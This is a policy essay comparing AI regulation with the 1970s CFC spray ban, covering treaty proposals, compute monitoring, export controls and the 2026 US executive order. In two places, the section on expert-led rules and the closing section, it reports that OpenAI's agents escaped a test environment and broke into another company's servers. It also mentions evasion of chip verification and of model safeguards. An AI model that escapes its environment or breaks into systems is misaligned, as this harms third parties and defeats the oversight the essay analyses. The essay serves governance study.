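In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) suggests agreements on a few applications with severe dangers and limited benefits, such as designing biological weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. Prohibiting these is sensible, but they are a tiny part of what people do with AI, and a general-purpose model may be able to help with them even if its maker never intended it to. Regulators could ban CFCs in deodorant sprays without restricting refrigerators, whereas the same AI model may help one person find a new drug and another make a poison.

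MIRI proposes restricting the next generation of models instead of particular uses. Under Scher's draft treaty, an international agency would prevent large training runs, the computations that produce new models, but people could keep using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that a halt would also reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so people who do not expect AI to escape control might still support it.

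This is the best reply, but it lacks the agencies' strongest argument from 1976, that a mistaken ban would do people little harm. A mistaken halt to AI would delay some of the benefits Koonin lists, including better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields. Someone who wants a halt therefore has to show that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify the delay, and experts disagree widely about that.

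Existing models are also a poorer substitute for new ones than roll-on deodorants were for CFC sprays. A hospital that wants a more accurate diagnostic system will not get it from last year's model.

Substitutes can appear after regulation, however. Solomon points out that CFC makers had no replacements ready when they began to accept controls. Solomon also cites the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90 percent. The companies said this was impossible, then did it somewhat late with the catalytic converter. Harris argues that AI companies likewise have no reason to look for a safer way to build AI until somebody puts pressure on them.

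The comparison with cars only partly supports Harris. Regulators could measure exhaust emissions, so car companies knew exactly what they had to achieve. A law requiring developers to make superintelligence 90 percent safer would be meaningless unless somebody could measure the danger.

### Few producers and something to measure

Nineteen companies made CFCs in 1975, and the hardware for the most advanced AI is also concentrated. Two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Scher estimates that about three factories make the central component of nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips as they left these factories.

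Regulators could also concentrate on the largest developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for rules that might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. The rules could cover what a company's models can do, how it guards its secrets and how it watches for sabotage by its own staff.

Koonin thinks this concentration is misleading because researchers publish their methods, anyone can rent computing power, and people can copy a finished model in seconds, whereas nobody could copy a CFC plant. Koonin and Scher seem to disagree partly because they are thinking of projects of different sizes. Koonin's example is training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines, which an outsider could not distinguish from running a weather forecast. Scher's is a data centre with 50,000 chips, each using about as much power as a home.

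Scher's treaty would cover clusters of more than about eight such chips, which together are worth $200,000 to $300,000. Clusters that small use no more power than a row of houses, so inspectors would probably miss many of them. Scher admits that small sites are much harder to find. A treaty limited to the biggest training runs would be easier to enforce, but it would fail if people learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

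Even after finding the chips, inspectors would need to know what people were doing with them. Scher describes three methods that researchers are still developing:

- The chips could report their own work. A government that owned them might tamper with the reports, and current chips are not secure enough to prevent it.
- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs need groups to exchange updates constantly, while answering users' questions needs little communication. Better methods of training across distant sites would weaken this approach.
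- The owner could declare each job, and inspectors could repeat a small part of it elsewhere to see whether the results matched.

CFCs were far easier to monitor than AI training is, because the gas ended up in air that anyone could sample, while a secret training run produces no comparable evidence that outsiders could detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising eight years after countries had banned it, and campaigners traced them to illegal production in China, as the Stimson Center recounts.

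In AI, the closest equivalent to an emission is computing power. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for it, backed by random audits and rising penalties. Under this proposal, companies could pay less by investing in safety.

Unlike a pound of CFC-11, which always carries the same amount of chlorine, a given amount of computing produces more capable models as researchers improve their methods. A limit on computing that is safe this year might be too high next year. Scher would therefore also restrict AI research, and acknowledges that verifying this restriction is a weak point in the plan.

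### An agreed mechanism and a law to use

By 1976 most ozone scientists accepted that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but they disagreed about how much. AI experts have no equally accepted account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes technical consensus as a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI. The spray ban suggests that less agreement can be enough, since American officials acted while scientists still disagreed about how large the danger was and what to do about it.

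It may already be possible to meet that lower standard for some hazards. Computer experts can explain step by step how a model that finds software flaws could help a criminal break into a bank, and they can test whether a model finds such flaws. It is much harder to test whether a future system would deceive its developers and seize power. This difference probably helps explain why the US government's 2026 framework measures cyber skills and not the risk of losing control.

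US federal officials have less legal authority over AI than they had over CFC sprays in the 1970s. The FDA could ban CFCs in hair spray under an existing law, and Congress gave the EPA authority over other sprays in October 1976. According to Just Security, the US administration could not lawfully require licences for AI unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one. The European Union has had an AI Act since 2024, and Koonin notes that California and New York have laws requiring safety measures and disclosure from leading developers. These laws provide some real power, but none of them gives US federal officials the kind of authority the EPA had over sprays in 1978.

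Congress could fill this gap in the law as quickly as it did in 1976, so the gap, unlike the technical obstacles, does not make AI inherently harder to regulate than CFCs.

### Companies and countries with something to lose

Johnson Wax saved money by giving up CFCs, and DuPont later expected to profit from substitutes. Solomon doubts that AI companies will think this way, because they expect to make enormous sums from the product itself. CFCs were a modest business for large chemical firms, which could move on to something else.

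Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion stock-market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. This 400-fold gap exaggerates the difference in size between the industries, because a company's stock-market value reflects many years of expected profits. Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is 30 times larger.

Some AI companies might nevertheless gain from a rule that bound their rivals. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it did not want to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. Such a company has a reason to support a common rule, much as American CFC makers wanted their European competitors to face the same limits. Thomas proposes that the industry write binding rules under government supervision,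 as parts of the financial industry do.

But a company can also gain from a weak rule that looks strict. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use their own safety tests and techniques partly to influence the law and reduce outside oversight. An industry-written rule could do the same unless officials can judge its quality themselves.

Foreign competition is the condition that differs most. The United States could ban CFC sprays on its own because hair spray had no military value. Advanced AI has military uses, and Koonin argues that a country's incentive to break an agreement would grow as the technology became more useful in war. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically impossible for both countries at present,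 partly because China could not accept outside inspection of its models.

There are two good replies. One is that the "race" has no finish line, as an article in Lawfare argues, so a short delay need not mean permanent defeat. The other is that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, and Scher both make this point. Aza Raskin, Harris's co-host, suggests that China might act first if it became convinced that such systems were uncontrollable.

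Miotti's argument is sound if governments believe the danger is real. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence will see a huge advantage in having it first, so agreement about how the danger arises would also do much to solve the problem of foreign rivals.

The incentive to leave is another difference. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), members may leave the ozone treaty once it has been in force for four years, but none has. Leaving would have brought trade restrictions and little benefit. By contrast, a country might leave an AI treaty just when it had the most to gain from leaving.

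Of the eight conditions, only the small number of leading producers holds fairly well for AI. Others hold only in part. AI has a measurable input but no reliable measure of harm, the mechanism is agreed for some dangers, and a few companies might gain from common rules. AI lacks the conditions that helped regulators most in 1976, a large use that people could easily give up and a cheap substitute.

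### What experts and officials did in 2026

Governments have acted on AI without those advantages. In 2026, American officials took two important steps largely without public involvement, although polls showed many Americans wanted stronger regulation.

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. The White House had postponed a signing in May over fears for American competitiveness, then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for review, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

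The scheme built on existing practice. The James Madison Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had let a Commerce Department centre test their models since 2024. The order still had quick effects. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted. The framework was reportedly ready in early August, but the administration did not publish it. Partly for that reason, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only.

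The government also used export controls, a much blunter tool. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew the models until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the department apparently acted because Amazon had warned that someone could get round a model's safeguards. *Transformer* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after the release. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes export-control law as a strained fit. The administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put AI models on the control list.

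The action showed that officials could remove a model from the market within days, whereas the spray ban took more than three years. But it is hard to know whether the 19-day withdrawal prevented any harm. Outsiders could not be sure that safety was the reason for it, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic.

### For and against leaving it to experts

These cases support the usual arguments for expert-led rules. Experts and officials can act quickly and target a specific danger. A worried public is less precise. In 1975, some shoppers gave up harmless sprays because they could not tell which ones contained CFCs. Specialists can also deal with a dangerous flaw before criminals or frightened customers hear about it.

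Capture is a serious drawback of expert-led regulation when the experts need the companies' permission to see the evidence, as METR did when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A legal right of access would make independent auditors less dependent on the companies.

Secrecy makes it hard to correct mistakes or detect favouritism. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls it "egregious" for the administration to classify how a supposedly voluntary system works, because the public and the companies' employees have a right to know. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing an unrepaired software flaw can help an attacker, whereas Molina and Rowland's paper did not make CFCs more dangerous. But officials could keep dangerous test questions secret and still publish the threshold, the procedure and the reasons for each decision. The James Madison Institute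 warns that a future administration could use control over releases as a political weapon, and the June action against Anthropic makes that fear reasonable.

Weak legitimacy is a problem abroad as well as at home. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* (2026) advises other countries to protect themselves against American export controls, for example by making it easy for businesses to switch to foreign models. Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) contrasts a summit of leaders and technology executives with the UN's panel of 40 researchers from many regions. The panel is more representative, but its members are still unelected experts.

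Executive orders on AI are also easier to reverse than the spray ban was. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out, and the June 2026 order could be revoked the same way. The spray ban was a published rule based on laws that Congress had passed, and it survived Ronald Reagan's presidency, although the EPA's unfinished proposal to restrict other uses of CFCs did not.

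The regulators of the 1970s also worked far more openly than the officials behind the 2026 framework. They published a proposal, invited comments and gave reasons, and David Pittle could criticize his own commission's refusals in public. Few ordinary people took part, but opponents could see what was being proposed. The 2026 framework has been faster partly because officials skipped these steps. Skipping them may be worthwhile in an emergency, but it is a poor basis for rules that companies and the public must live with for years.

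### What one correct warning can prove

Molina and Rowland were right about the chemistry of CFCs before anyone had observed damage. People who doubt warnings about AI often point to earlier technologies that did not cause the disasters critics predicted, and the CFC case is a counterexample to the strongest version of that argument, which treats every early alarm as false. The case also shows that a lack of visible harm can be weak evidence of safety when the harm takes decades to develop.

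The CFC case cannot show how often such warnings are right. If one past warning were picked at random and proved correct, that would be some evidence that correct warnings are common. But someone who searched history for a correct warning would probably find one whether 5 percent or 80 percent of all warnings were correct. People who compare AI with CFCs have usually chosen the case because it ended well. Solomon's other examples (smog, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT) come from the book *Solvable*, so they were also selected from successes.

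Researchers studying the stratosphere in the 1970s also warned about supersonic aircraft and nitrogen fertilisers, and those warnings held up less well. Their record looks worse when all three warnings are counted than it does for CFCs alone, but three related warnings are far too few to estimate how often expert warnings prove right.

A better estimate would start with a list of expert warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, with a clear test for whether each had come true. It would need a separate category for dangers that governments prevented, since a disaster may not happen either because the warning was wrong or because a law worked. The share of warnings that came true might still be a poor guide to AI if most of them concerned chemicals or machines that could not act on their own.

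Within about a year of Molina and Rowland's paper, balloon flights had supported its warning by confirming that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke apart there. The nearest equivalent for AI is an incident such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. It confirms that AI agents can get out of a controlled environment and do damage, but not that a future system could stay out of human control or cause a catastrophe.
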